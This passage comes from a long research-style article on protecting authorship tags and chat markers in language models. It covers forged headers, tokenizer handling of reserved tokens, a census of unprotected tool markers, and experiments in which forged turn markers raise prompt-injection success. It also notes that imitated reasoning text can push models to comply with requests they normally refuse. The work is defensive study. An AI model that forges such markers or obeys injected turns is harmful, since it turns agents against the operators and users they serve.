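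"Author: human" is 13 characters long, so a marker every eight characters would always split it, and the model would no longer receive the sequence of token ids it saw in training. But a model that can still summarise a marked email can probably still read a marked header. The header would lose the extra influence it gained in training but keep its ordinary meaning, which was enough to change the models' choices in the experiments on stated sources.

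Marking also relies on the model to follow the operator's explanation. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this did little to reduce their bias and sometimes increased it. A predictor may not follow instructions at all, and it might continue marked text by writing more marked text. It would have to learn from training documents that a header inside marked text doesn't count.

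Schuster and colleagues tried this kind of training on a small model, teaching it to give the same answers to repeated text as the original model gave without the repetition. They also told it to consider how credible its sources were. For conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. A developer could try the same method on forged headers by training the model to make the same predictions whether or not the marked text contains a header.

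### Adding a secret string

The operator can also put a random string in every genuine header. A string of 16 hexadecimal digits has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a forger has practically no chance of guessing it.

If the secret string in the header is always the same, the model can learn it in training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned models on text in which random strings indicated whether a passage was useful. In later fine-tuning, the models learned more from passages with the "useful" string. But if a fixed string leaks once, anyone who has it can forge any header. The model might write the string in its own output, especially if the developer trained it to predict the labels.

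A string that changes with every request is safer, but the model can't learn it in advance. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key to compute new tags for each query. Some tags surround the user's instructions and the outside text, and others mark parts of the output. The model answers every instruction it finds but puts only its answer to the user inside the authorised tag, and the software discards the rest. This reduced the success rate of prompt injection to nearly zero on GPT-3.5. On Llama 3, the success rate was zero even for attacks optimised using the model's own parameters.

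Wang and colleagues argue that random tags alone are not enough, because an attacker can leave the tags in place and tell the model to ignore the rule about them. Their method therefore also selects worked examples similar to the user's request, with and without an attack, and gives them to the model. For author headers, the operator could state the current string on the first line, and the model would have to trust only headers that repeat it. A predictor could learn this from training documents in which headers with the right string were accurate and those with a wrong string were not. It might still give some weight to a header with no string, since "Author: human" means something in ordinary English.

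The operator also has to keep the string secret. In a conversation, it must change at every turn, or a user who sees it in one reply can type it in the next message. The string doesn't protect against someone who has the model's weights.

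## How does software keep users from typing a reserved tag?

A reserved tag is protected by its token id, so the string that represents it doesn't need to be secret. Engineers write that string in templates and configuration files, and anyone can type it. The operator's software determines whether the typed characters reach the model as the reserved id or as ordinary text.

Qwen3, a family of open-weight chat models from Alibaba, opens each turn with a reserved marker written as twelve characters. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways these characters can reach the model, as one reserved id or as six ordinary subwords. Both decode to the same text, so the user's request and the operator's logs look the same either way.

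### Two ways to build a prompt

Suppose a user asks a Qwen3 chatbot what the turn marker does and pastes its twelve characters into the question. The software now has to add the genuine markers and the role name around the message. The simplest method fills in the chat template as text and tokenizes the result:

```
prompt = ""
for message in conversation:
    prompt += START_TEXT + message.role + newline
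    prompt += message.text + END_TEXT + newline
ids = tokenize(prompt)
```

Before the tokenizer cuts text into subwords, it searches for the written forms of its reserved tokens and replaces each one with its id. By that point, the template and the user's message are a single string, so a marker typed by the user gets the same id as one added by the template. The model then receives what looks like a new turn in the middle of the user's message.

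A safer method tokenizes the text of each message separately and adds the reserved ids itself:

```
ids = []
for message in conversation:
    ids += [START_ID]
    ids += encode_ordinary(message.role + newline)
    ids += encode_ordinary(message.text)
    ids += [END_ID]
    ids += encode_ordinary(newline)
```

The function `encode_ordinary` skips the search for reserved tokens, so the user's marker becomes six subwords. The only reserved ids in the prompt are those the operator's code put there. The user can still ask about the marker because the model receives all twelve of its characters.

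This protection exists only in the ids, so converting them back to text removes it. If another program decodes the safe prompt and tokenizes it again in the usual way, the six subwords become the reserved id. Zhan and colleagues therefore argue that the defence should be applied when the tokenizer is called and cannot be built into the string. An operator who passes conversations between programs needs to keep the messages separate or send the ids.

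The model's output needs the same care. If an answer explaining the marker includes its characters, the software may save that answer as text and include it in the next prompt. The first method then converts those characters into a reserved id that neither the operator nor the user placed.

The unsafe method is common. Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models. They put the written forms of six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool outputs, and every one reached the model as its reserved id.

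### What the libraries do by default

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error instead of encoding text that contains the written form of a reserved token, unless the caller has explicitly allowed that token. This check is in the encoding function, as shown in a copy of the source code hosted by Gemfury, a package repository. Reserved tokens are usually called "special tokens" in software. The documentation for a Dart version of tiktoken, pub.dev's *encode method*, explains that such text could trick a model into doing something its operators don't want.

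Raising an error is safe, but it denies an answer to a user with an innocent question about the marker, and it lets anyone who can edit a web page stop the software from processing that page by adding a marker. Operators therefore have a reason to switch the error off, and the names of the two settings make it easy to choose the wrong one. Emptying the list of "disallowed" special tokens makes tiktoken encode typed markers as ordinary text, although it sounds dangerous. The end-of-document marker, for example, becomes seven ordinary tokens. Adding all special tokens to the "allowed" list also stops the errors, but it turns typed markers into reserved ids.

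Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and publishes software for running them, chose a different default. According to its *Tokenizer* documentation, the `split_special_tokens` option is off unless the operator turns it on. While it is off, the tokenizer converts a typed marker to its reserved id without an error. When it is on, the tokenizer splits a three-character marker for the start of a text into three ordinary tokens.

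If the operator turns this option on and tokenizes the whole prompt as one string, the genuine markers break into subwords along with any the user typed. The option therefore only helps when the software tokenizes untrusted text separately from the template.

Harmony, the chat format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, separates reserved tokens from text for the operator. Its format guide lists seven reserved tokens and their ids, such as 200006 for the start of a message and 200007 for its end, and recommends a library that converts messages directly to ids. In version 0.0.3 of the library, *encoding.rs* has separate functions for reserved tokens and text. The function for reserved tokens raises an error unless the result is exactly one id, and the function for text never produces a reserved id. Message text, role names and user names all go through the text function, so a user can't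 forge a reserved token by choosing it as a display name.

PyTorch's torchtune, a library for fine-tuning models, also keeps the two operations separate. Its *Llama3Tokenizer*, a version of tiktoken set up with the special tokens of Meta's Llama 3, encodes message text as regular text and has a separate function for encoding a special token on purpose. vLLM also has a safe renderer for at least one model format. Its *inkling encoding* requires the tokenizer to supply one function that turns text into a list of ids and another that turns a special token into a single id. The risk therefore depends on the software version and the model's format, so an operator can't infer it from the serving program's name alone.

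### When the operator's own tag becomes ordinary text

Safe encoding can also split a tag that a developer adds on purpose. Torchtune lets developers add a template around each message, such as the instruction tags in Llama 2 and Mistral models. According to the documentation for its Llama 4 tokenizer, the added text is tokenized as normal text. A developer who put the written form of a reserved tag in such a template would train the model on a few subwords and leave the tag's own input vector unused.

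OpenAI's Harmony format reserves token id 200003 for a marker that gives the type of data in a tool call. One example in OpenAI's guide includes the marker's characters in the content-type field. But version 0.0.3 of the Harmony library encodes that field as ordinary text, so, judging from the code, the model would receive subwords instead of id 200003.

An operator could make the same mistake with an authorship tag. If they type "HUMAN_TAG" at the top of a prompt and the software encodes it as ordinary text, the model doesn't receive the reserved tag. The software raises no error, and the output may still look human because the word "HUMAN" carries its ordinary meaning. The operator would have to inspect the token ids to notice the problem.

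Harmony's parser, which divides the model's output into messages, also recognises the start and end of each message by id. vLLM's *harmony utils* code passes it the output ids one at a time. If the parser searched the decoded text instead, it would treat a marker that the model only quoted as the start of a new message. In version 0.0.3, the parser does search the decoded text of a message's header for some markers, including those for the message's channel (for example, private reasoning or the final answer) and for the type of data in a tool call. There, it can't distinguish a reserved id from subwords with the same spelling.

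### Tokens that the Hugging Face option misses

The Hugging Face option covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. If a developer adds a token to the vocabulary without declaring it special, the tokenizer converts its written form to the token's id whether or not the option is on.

Zhan and colleagues checked how often this happens. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded the written form of every added token with the option off and with it on. If the result was the same single id both times, the option had not worked on that token.

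Many of the 400 models shared a tokenizer configuration, which left 67 distinct ones. In 33 of these, the option missed at least one marker for tool calls, tool outputs or the model's reasoning. The 33 configurations covered 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The number of missed markers ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. The table gives the results for some well-known models:

| Models | Added tokens the option misses | Tool and reasoning markers among them |
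|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 | 0 |

Qwen3 declares its turn marker special but not the markers around tool outputs, so the option protects the turn marker and leaves the tool-output markers unprotected. An agent is most likely to encounter text from a stranger in tool outputs. A web page could contain the marker that ends a tool output, followed by one that begins another, and the model would receive both as reserved ids.

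The researchers counted a marker only if someone could introduce its id by writing its characters in a message. They left out markers that the template adds anyway. An extra copy of one of those could also mislead the model, so they describe their count as a lower bound. But they grouped reasoning markers with tool markers, so the census doesn't establish that all 33 configurations expose the boundary of a tool output.

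The census also covers only the option itself, not how operators use it. Some of these models may run behind software that encodes messages safely, like the Harmony library. Operators who use the unsafe method and have never turned the option on are worse off than the census suggests, because they leave the declared markers exposed too.

### Building a safe encoder

Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that covers the tokens the option misses. It tokenizes the operator's text normally and the untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't search for reserved tokens. The copy is otherwise identical, so untrusted text without markers gets the same ids as before.

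Calling the tokenizer's subword stage directly bypasses the search, but it mishandles some text because that stage depends on earlier ones. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page for its lower-level Tokenizers library describes four stages: normalising the raw text, splitting it into word-level pieces, turning the pieces into subwords and ids, and making final changes such as adding special tokens. When Zhan and colleagues called the third stage directly, the tokenizer dropped leading spaces, lost accents stored separately from their letters, and returned nothing for emoji. It still worked on plain English characters, which an engineer would probably use to test whether a marker had been split.

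Removing the search is also not enough if the reserved token is part of the original vocabulary. Most subword tokenizers start from single bytes and repeatedly join neighbouring pieces using rules learned from data. If developers add a token after that vocabulary is complete, the joining rules can't produce it. But Kimi-K2's five tool markers are in the original vocabulary, so the encoder needs another way to keep typed text from being encoded as their ids.

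For such tokenizers, the encoder considers every way to cut the text into vocabulary entries, removes any that uses a reserved entry, and takes the shortest one left. Suppose the imaginary tag HUMAN_TAG were in the original vocabulary, alongside the ordinary entries "HUMAN", "_", "TAG" and "_TAG". These are some of the possible cuts:

| Cut | Number of tokens | Permitted in untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|
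| HUMAN_TAG | 1 | No |
| HUMAN + _TAG | 2 | Yes |
| HUMAN + _ + TAG | 3 | Yes |

The encoder would choose the two-token version. There is always a permitted way to split the text, because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes, which can represent any text. On Kimi-K2, this method kept out all five reserved ids, and decoding gave back the original text exactly.

The safe encoder seems to do little harm to normal use. It changed none of the tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, two benchmarks for AI agents, and a model that receives the same token ids has no reason to do worse. Only text that quotes a marker changes, such as a manual for a chat template. The researchers also ran 57 ordinary AgentDojo tasks three times each, and the agents completed 69.0% with safe encoding and 64.9% without it. That difference is well within the noise, and this test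 is weaker evidence than the token comparison because it could reliably detect only differences of about 13.6 points or more.

### Adding an authorship tag to a vocabulary

Most developers who add an authorship tag to an existing model will probably use a library function such as Hugging Face's `add_tokens`, which does not mark new tokens as special by default. According to the documentation, changing this setting "mostly changes the normalization behavior", so a developer could easily miss that it also affects who can forge the tag.

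With the default setting, anyone who types the nine characters of HUMAN_TAG produces the tag's id, and turning on `split_special_tokens` doesn't prevent this. The developer may still believe the tag is protected, because it has its own id and trains normally. This could be worse than using a text header, because a model relies more on a label that only the trainer placed during training.

Declaring the tag special lets the option apply to it but doesn't turn the option on. An operator still has to encode untrusted text separately and insert the tag by its id. Hugging Face puts new tokens at the end of the vocabulary, after the entries that the joining rules can produce, so an encoder that doesn't search for reserved tokens can't produce them.

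Checking whether a token is declared special can also be confusing. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to determine if a token is special*, a user reported that a header marker for Llama 3.1 was missing from the library's list of all special tokens, but another user found that the tokenizer's configuration file declared it special. The test in the census avoids this problem by encoding the tag's written form both ways and comparing the ids. An operator can also have the software reject any finished prompt whose untrusted part contains a reserved id.

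Declaring a tag as a special token can also hide it from output. Hugging Face's software can leave special tokens out when it converts ids to text, and many operators use this setting to produce clean answers. If the model generated an authorship tag halfway through an answer with this setting on, people reading the text wouldn't see the tag. A program that monitors the model for unexpected changes of author therefore has to examine the ids.

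Training data needs the same protection as prompts. Once a model is public, manuals, bug reports and forum posts will contain the written form of its tag. If the developer tokenizes those pages with reserved-token matching on, the tag's id will appear where the developer never put it, and the model will learn to rely on it less. The developer can prevent this by encoding all document text as ordinary text.

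Encoding the tag's characters as subwords can also teach the model that the spelling alone doesn't introduce a new author, because the model will occasionally encounter them in the middle of a document whose author doesn't change. There may be too few of these examples to have much effect, but a developer could add more.

### StruQ and its successors

*StruQ* (2024), the defence against prompt injection described earlier, combines reserved delimiters between the instruction and the data with a filter and matching training. Without the filter, an attacker could write the delimiters in the data, and the tokenizer might convert them to reserved ids. The training is also necessary because the model might otherwise follow instructions in either section, despite the delimiters. An authorship tag similarly needs protection at the tokenizer and training that teaches the model what the tag means.

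The filter that Zhan and colleagues built deletes markers, so a question about a marker reaches the model with its subject missing, and nobody can recover the original text. Their encoder keeps every character and can be reversed, but a model may still respond to a marker's spelling after the marker has lost its reserved id. The filter is safer for an operator who never needs to process text about markers, while a coding assistant would need the encoder.

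StruQ's successors mainly changed the training. *SecAlign* (2025) uses preference optimisation to train the model on pairs of answers, making the one that follows the operator's instruction more likely relative to the one that follows an instruction hidden in the data. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) applied this approach to a general-purpose model. Zhan and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test of all three defences with their method, which gives the model the same forged marker once with its reserved id and once as subwords. The test would show whether the training made the model less responsive to the reserved token itself or only to the wording of an attack.

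Other researchers have tried to mark a whole text instead of its boundaries. *Instructional Segment Embedding* and *ASIDE* separate instructions from data when token ids become input vectors. A United States patent granted to the company Preamble in October 2024 describes incompatible sets of tokens for trusted and untrusted text. If the two never share an id, an attacker can't imitate trusted text by typing. A developer could extend this idea to authorship and mark every word by its type of author, but that would change the model more than adding two vocabulary entries would.

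### Whoever runs the model controls the tokenizer

All these protections work only if the person who might forge a tag can supply nothing but text. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can bypass the tokenizer and its protections by supplying ids directly. Zhan and colleagues did so for their experiments, giving vLLM their prompts as lists of ids, and in one experiment they supplied input vectors instead of ids.

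Keeping the ids secret isn't practical for an open-weight model either. OpenAI publishes the ids for Harmony's markers because other people need them to run gpt-oss, which doesn't work correctly without the Harmony format. The ids for an authorship tag would have to be public too if outside operators were meant to use it.

A person who runs the model is its operator, so a tag they place is not a forgery in the sense used here. If their software encodes text safely, the tag can still protect them against forged copies in web pages and messages. But the original developer loses control over how other operators use the tag. An operator can put the "human" tag on any text, or fine-tune the model until the tag means something else.

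A company that keeps its weights private and accepts only text from customers can enforce the rules for its tags, but customers can't easily check that it does. Zhan and colleagues found higher attack success on Qwen3-8B than an earlier study that used a hosted service, and they point out that nobody outside such a service can observe how it tokenizes text. If the service encodes text safely, customers can't place a reserved author tag by typing it. To let them choose an author, the company would have to offer a separate setting and have its own software insert the id.

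## How much of a reserved tag's force lies in the token, and how much in its spelling?

When software encodes a typed marker as subwords, it removes the reserved id but leaves the spelling in the prompt, and a model could respond to either. Chang and others (2026) found that forged chat markers raised the success of prompt injection on one benchmark from about 5% to 32%, but their result doesn't show whether the ids or the characters were responsible. Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of the ids from that of the spelling by giving models prompts that decode to the same characters and differ only in their ids.

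### Same characters, different ids

They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which each case pairs a user's request with a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The researchers put forged turn markers around the instruction so it looked like a separate turn of the conversation. An attack succeeded if the model's next message called the tool the attacker named.

Splitting the markers into subwords removes their reserved ids, but it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could change the model's behaviour on its own. The researchers therefore added a control that keeps the reserved ids and gains the same number of tokens elsewhere, by cutting ordinary words in the tool result into smaller pieces. The table uses a made-up prompt of 1,000 tokens and the 16 extra tokens that are typical of Qwen3:

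| Version | Forged markers | Ordinary words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Reserved ids | Usual tokens | 1,000 |
| Control | Reserved ids | Some cut into smaller pieces | 1,016 |
| Subwords | Ordinary subwords | Usual tokens | 1,016 |

The control and the subword version have the same characters and the same length. Zhan and colleagues call the difference between them the identity gap:

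identity gap = attack success with reserved ids (control) − attack success with subwords

If anything, this understates the effect of the reserved ids. The control contains word fragments that the tokenizer would not normally produce, while the split markers use its standard encoding, so any confusion the fragments cause lowers success in the control. For chat models the confusion is usually mild. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, cut the text of 20 benchmarks at random places and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7%.

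Zhan and colleagues ran each model three to five times on the same 400 cases. Results varied slightly between runs even though the software always picked the most probable token, so they accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. These are the success rates for attacks that tried to make the agent call a harmful tool:

| Model | Reserved ids (control) | Subwords | Plain-word labels | Identity gap (points) |
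|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8 |

On the first three models, most of the forged markers' force came from the reserved ids. In the plain-word column, labels such as "System:" replaced the markers. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the split markers, which keep the spelling but not the reserved ids, did worse than these plain labels, so the spelling gave the attacker no advantage over ordinary words. On Qwen3-8B, the split markers did 55 points better than the plain labels.

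For attacks that tried to steal data, the gaps were 50 points on Llama, 66 on GLM and 39 on Seed-OSS, but Qwen3-8B had no significant gap.

The extra tokens had almost no effect. The control stayed within 1.7 points of the default encoding on every model. The researchers also moved the extra tokens next to the markers to test whether a disturbance there mattered. This lowered the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama, and only when the extra tokens came just after a marker. Even then, the gap stayed above 40 points.

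The researchers also tested how sensitive the models were to spelling by changing the case of one letter in each split marker, which left the number of tokens the same. Attack success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points on the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, attacks using subwords succeeded 35.8% of the time, down from 75.3%, while the success rate with reserved ids rose slightly. The identity gap between the two grew from 8 points to 50.

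They conclude that Qwen3-8B can work out from the text that a new turn seems to have begun, but only by reasoning. With the reserved ids, it acts on the forged turn without that step. A general loss of ability can't explain the result, because it would have lowered success with the reserved ids too. When it didn't act on the forged turn, the model mostly called no tool. In a run that tested both settings side by side, the share of outputs with no tool call rose from 25% to 64% in the subword version.

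Turning off reasoning also widened the gap on Qwen3-32B, from 18 points to 35. It barely changed the gap on GLM-4.5, where only 12% of attacks with subwords had succeeded in the first place.

The 8-point gap on Qwen3-8B also depends on how the forged conversation is written. Zhan and colleagues wrote two more versions, and across the three the gap ranged from about zero to 19 points on Qwen3-8B and from 55 to 62 on Llama. An operator who tested Qwen3-8B with only one version could easily conclude that the reserved ids make no difference.

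### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent scores only the model's next message. AgentDojo lets an agent work through a whole task and counts an attack as successful only if the tools achieve the attacker's goal. Over 409 pairs of user task and attack, the identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

These gaps are smaller partly because attacks on complete tasks fail more often whatever the encoding. In a second set of tasks, which added Llama and Seed-OSS, the default encoding gave success rates between 2.4% and 41.3%. Subword encoding could still cut success by more than half, from 30.2% to 4.7% on Qwen3-8B's travel tasks and from 19.1% to 6.7% on Llama's banking tasks. The default encoding had the higher success rate in all ten combinations of model and task type, but the difference was significant in every run in only six.

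The markers around tool outputs, which the Hugging Face option often misses, have the same kind of force. When the researchers built a forgery from those markers alone, the gap ranged from 9 to 20 points across the four models they tested.

An attacker who searches for substitutes for the reserved markers regains most of the lost success, so safe encoding is only a partial defence.

### One vector at the marker's position

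A reserved id affects the model through its input vector. To test whether that vector was responsible for the gap, Zhan and colleagues kept the prompt's length and every other vector the same and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the forged markers. They ran all 510 harmful-tool cases in the benchmark:

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
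| Mean of its subwords' vectors | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| No replacement, marker split into subwords | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama, replacing the reserved token's vector with the mean of the vectors for the subwords that spell it lowered the marker's force by about 40 points, so the reserved vector holds something that this average can't reproduce. Replacing it with another reserved token's vector kept nearly all of the force. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, but its reserved and subword versions differed by only about 6 points, so the test had little to detect.

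A different reserved token worked almost as well, which suggests that these models respond to something reserved tokens have in common, and not only to the exact token that normally starts a turn. The researchers chose replacement tokens that had well-trained vectors and their own functions. The Qwen3 token marks the end of a text, and the Llama token marks a built-in tool call. Both signal some kind of boundary, which may be why they worked well as substitutes.

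### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat model by training it on example conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out when the reserved markers gain their influence.

They couldn't count successful attacks, because a base model doesn't end its turn and its output runs on. Instead they supplied the start of a tool call and compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the first token of two names, the attacker's tool and the user's. The figures show how much further the reserved ids moved the scores towards the attacker's tool than the subwords did:

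| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Each added point multiplies the odds of the model choosing the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2.7. After tuning, the reserved ids multiplied those odds by about 2,500 on Qwen3-1.7B but by only 1.4 on Seed-OSS. None of the base models favoured the reserved ids, and two favoured the subwords.

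The direction of the change is more informative than its size. Seed-OSS had an identity gap of 59 points in the attack experiment but the smallest logit gap of the three tuned models here, so the two measures rank models differently.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the change to where the markers appear during tuning. They appear only where a new turn really begins, so their vectors can come to signal that an instruction may follow. The experiment supports this advantage of exclusive use, described earlier, for chat markers, but it didn't vary how often the markers appeared in misleading places during training.

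### Why an earlier study saw no effect

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. When they split each reserved marker into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depended on text that looked like a tag and was "not strictly contingent on specific special tokens".

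Deng and colleagues' measure was already near its maximum because they chose cases in which the forged template worked and a plain injection failed. When Zhan and colleagues selected their own cases in a similar way, every Qwen3-8B case began with a probability above 99%. Splitting the markers into characters lowered the average by only 0.14 points, but it reduced the share of attacks that Qwen3-8B carried out by 54 points compared with a control of equal length. On Llama, where the starting probability was lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

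The reproduction may not be exact. Deng and colleagues say they measured the probability of the token that opens a tool call, while Zhan and colleagues supplied that opening and measured the probability of the tool's name. Supplying the opening also hides every case where the model would not have called a tool. But both measures started so close to 100% that neither could have shown much of a loss.

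Splitting the markers hardly changed the probability, but it did change the attention scores that Deng and colleagues also measured. Attention is roughly how much weight the model gives to each part of the prompt when it produces the next token. After the split, the score for the attacker's text fell from 10.82 to 6.22, while the score for the user's request fell only from 6.87 to 5.67. The model was therefore processing the split markers differently from the intact ones.

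### What carries over to an authorship tag

Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on an authorship tag, and there are good reasons to expect a different result. Models learn to respond to chat markers during instruction tuning, and the text after a marker may be an instruction they have to follow. An authorship tag would be learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on large collections of documents. It would identify the text's source, as Gao and colleagues' URL headers did, without signaling that there is anything to obey.

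The base models' lack of response to chat markers is therefore weak evidence of how a predictor would treat an authorship tag. An authorship tag would appear at the top of millions of ordinary documents, which chat markers do little to predict.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula as Higuchi and colleagues to show who controls a model's guess about a missing label. If the model has to infer the source from the text so far, whoever writes the text controls the inference, so a few Reddit-style sentences can make the model continue as if it were on Reddit. If the operator supplies the source, that inference drops out of the formula. A tag in the prompt would only approximate this, because the text would still affect the model's inference. Castillo and colleagues put their labels in a separate channel that the model's text can't change.

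In these terms, an identity gap for authorship would measure how much more the reserved id affects a model's judgment of who wrote a text than the same characters do as subwords. A large gap would mean that safe encoding removes most of the force of a typed "human" tag. If the gap were close to zero, keeping the id away from users would achieve little, because typing the tag would have nearly the same effect.

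The chat results also leave open whether a reserved token can show who wrote a passage as well as where it starts. In Qwen3 and Llama, the role name is an ordinary word after the reserved marker. When Zhan and colleagues changed the forged role from "system" to "user", the gap on these models moved by no more than 3 points. GLM-4.5 is more like an authorship scheme because its reserved markers themselves name the role, but attacks with reserved ids succeeded about as often for both roles. These models may have learned mainly to treat the markers as the start of a new turn, whereas a predictor has to distinguish "human" from "AI".

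### The same experiment for authorship tags

A developer could begin by training a predictor with one reserved tag for human documents and another for AI documents. The labels should come from records of who wrote each document, not from a classifier. The developer could otherwise follow Fan and colleagues' *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which left the labels out of the loss and mixed labelled and unlabelled documents nine to one.

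The developer can test several spellings on the same trained model, because the model was trained on the tag's id, not its written name. The tag could be named HUMAN_TAG in one test and a meaningless string of letters in another. If writing the name out in ordinary subwords works only for HUMAN_TAG, the model is responding to the ordinary meaning of "human". A new tag's spelling should have little force beyond what its words mean, because it has no history on the web, unlike the markers of popular chat models.

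Each prompt would need at least five versions:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Reserved | The tag's id |
| Control | The tag's id, with extra tokens elsewhere |
| Subwords | The characters of the tag's name |
| Text header | "Author: human" |
| No label | The text alone |

The control needs more care with base models than with chat models. Zheng and colleagues found that base models treat unusual fragments as misspellings and imitate them. When they gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 prompts cut into single characters, at most 32% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. Instruction-tuned models wrote normally, though they too seemed to process the prompts as badly misspelt text. A predictor might therefore treat the control's fragments as evidence of a careless human typist, which would spoil a test of authorship.

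A short tag name would reduce the problem, since it would add only one or two tokens when split. The developer could also cut some training documents in unusual ways, so the model learns that odd fragments are not evidence about the author. Comparing the reserved version with the control would show whether any effect remained.

A tag's force could be measured with questions that have competing valid answers, where the label should decide between them. Tool calls wouldn't work as a measure, because a predictor isn't carrying out instructions. *MAPLE* (2026) uses such questions to study geographic labels on news, and notes that the method would work for other kinds of source. For authorship, a prompt might begin "My earliest memory is". A person could continue with a scene from childhood, while an AI might explain that it has no childhood to remember.

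The developer would write both continuations in advance and compare their probabilities:

margin = log p(human continuation | prompt) − log p(AI continuation | prompt)

The identity gap for the "human" tag is the margin in the control minus the margin with subwords. Suppose, for example, that the margin is 3 with the reserved tag and 1 with subwords. The gap is 2, so the odds of the human continuation over the AI one are about 7.4 times (e²) as high with the reserved id as with the subwords. For the "AI" tag, the sign should be reversed. This margin can't get stuck near 100%, as the probabilities did in the earlier study of Qwen3-8B.

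The prompts should also vary in how strongly they already suggest an author, because a tag that works only on neutral text would be of little use on a document that sounds like an AI. Some prompts should place the tag at the top, where the operator would put it, and others partway through an outside document, where a forger would. Classifiers like the role probes of Ye and colleagues could also measure which author the model seems to represent internally.

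Replacing vectors would be even more informative here than it was with chat markers. The developer would put the AI tag's vector in the human tag's position and check whether the margin changes sign. If it doesn't, the model has learned only that a labelled document is starting. *Optimal Corpus Aware Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) freezes a trained translation model and adjusts the input vector of a single source tag. A developer could do the same with an author tag to find out how much of the distinction between authors a single vector can hold.

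The developer should repeat the test if the predictor later goes through instruction tuning. In all three of Zhan and colleagues' comparisons, tuning changed how strongly the model responded to reserved markers. Tuning might weaken an authorship tag that the tuning data never uses, or teach the model to treat any reserved token as the start of a new turn.

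## Can a text's style overrule its label?

A text's author label and its style are both evidence of who wrote it, and they can conflict. Chat models face a similar conflict when a genuine tag marks a passage as tool output but the passage reads like a user's message. In experiments on chat roles, models often follow the style instead of the tag, although this varies between models.

### Role probes

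Ye and colleagues measured the conflict between style and label with role probes. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates which role a model's internal state at one token reflects. That state is the list of numbers the model has computed for the token at a given layer.

To train the probes, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage, wrapping each copy in the tags of a different role: system, user, assistant, tool, or the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. They trained the probes to identify the tags from the model's internal states at the words between them. Those words were the same in all five copies, so the probes could learn only from the differences the tags made to the internal states.

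They then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside one pair of user tags. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each passage's original role:

| Passage and role | Correct tags | No tags | All inside user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
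| Model's reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Inside user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Because the probes had learned only from tags, the scores without tags suggest that text that sounds like reasoning changes the model's internal state in much the same way as a reasoning tag does.

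The researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations based on messages from real users. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as if a web page had imitated a user. These are the scores for the users' messages:

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
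| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score in the middle column dropped by only 3 to 12 points. It would have dropped to about zero if the tags had determined the role.

A cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token id from "The" mid-sentence. The version without a space strongly raised the reasoning score, and the ordinary version did not. Ye and colleagues also found that text imitating a model's reasoning could get models to comply with requests they normally refuse, and that rewriting it in plainer prose removed most of the effect.

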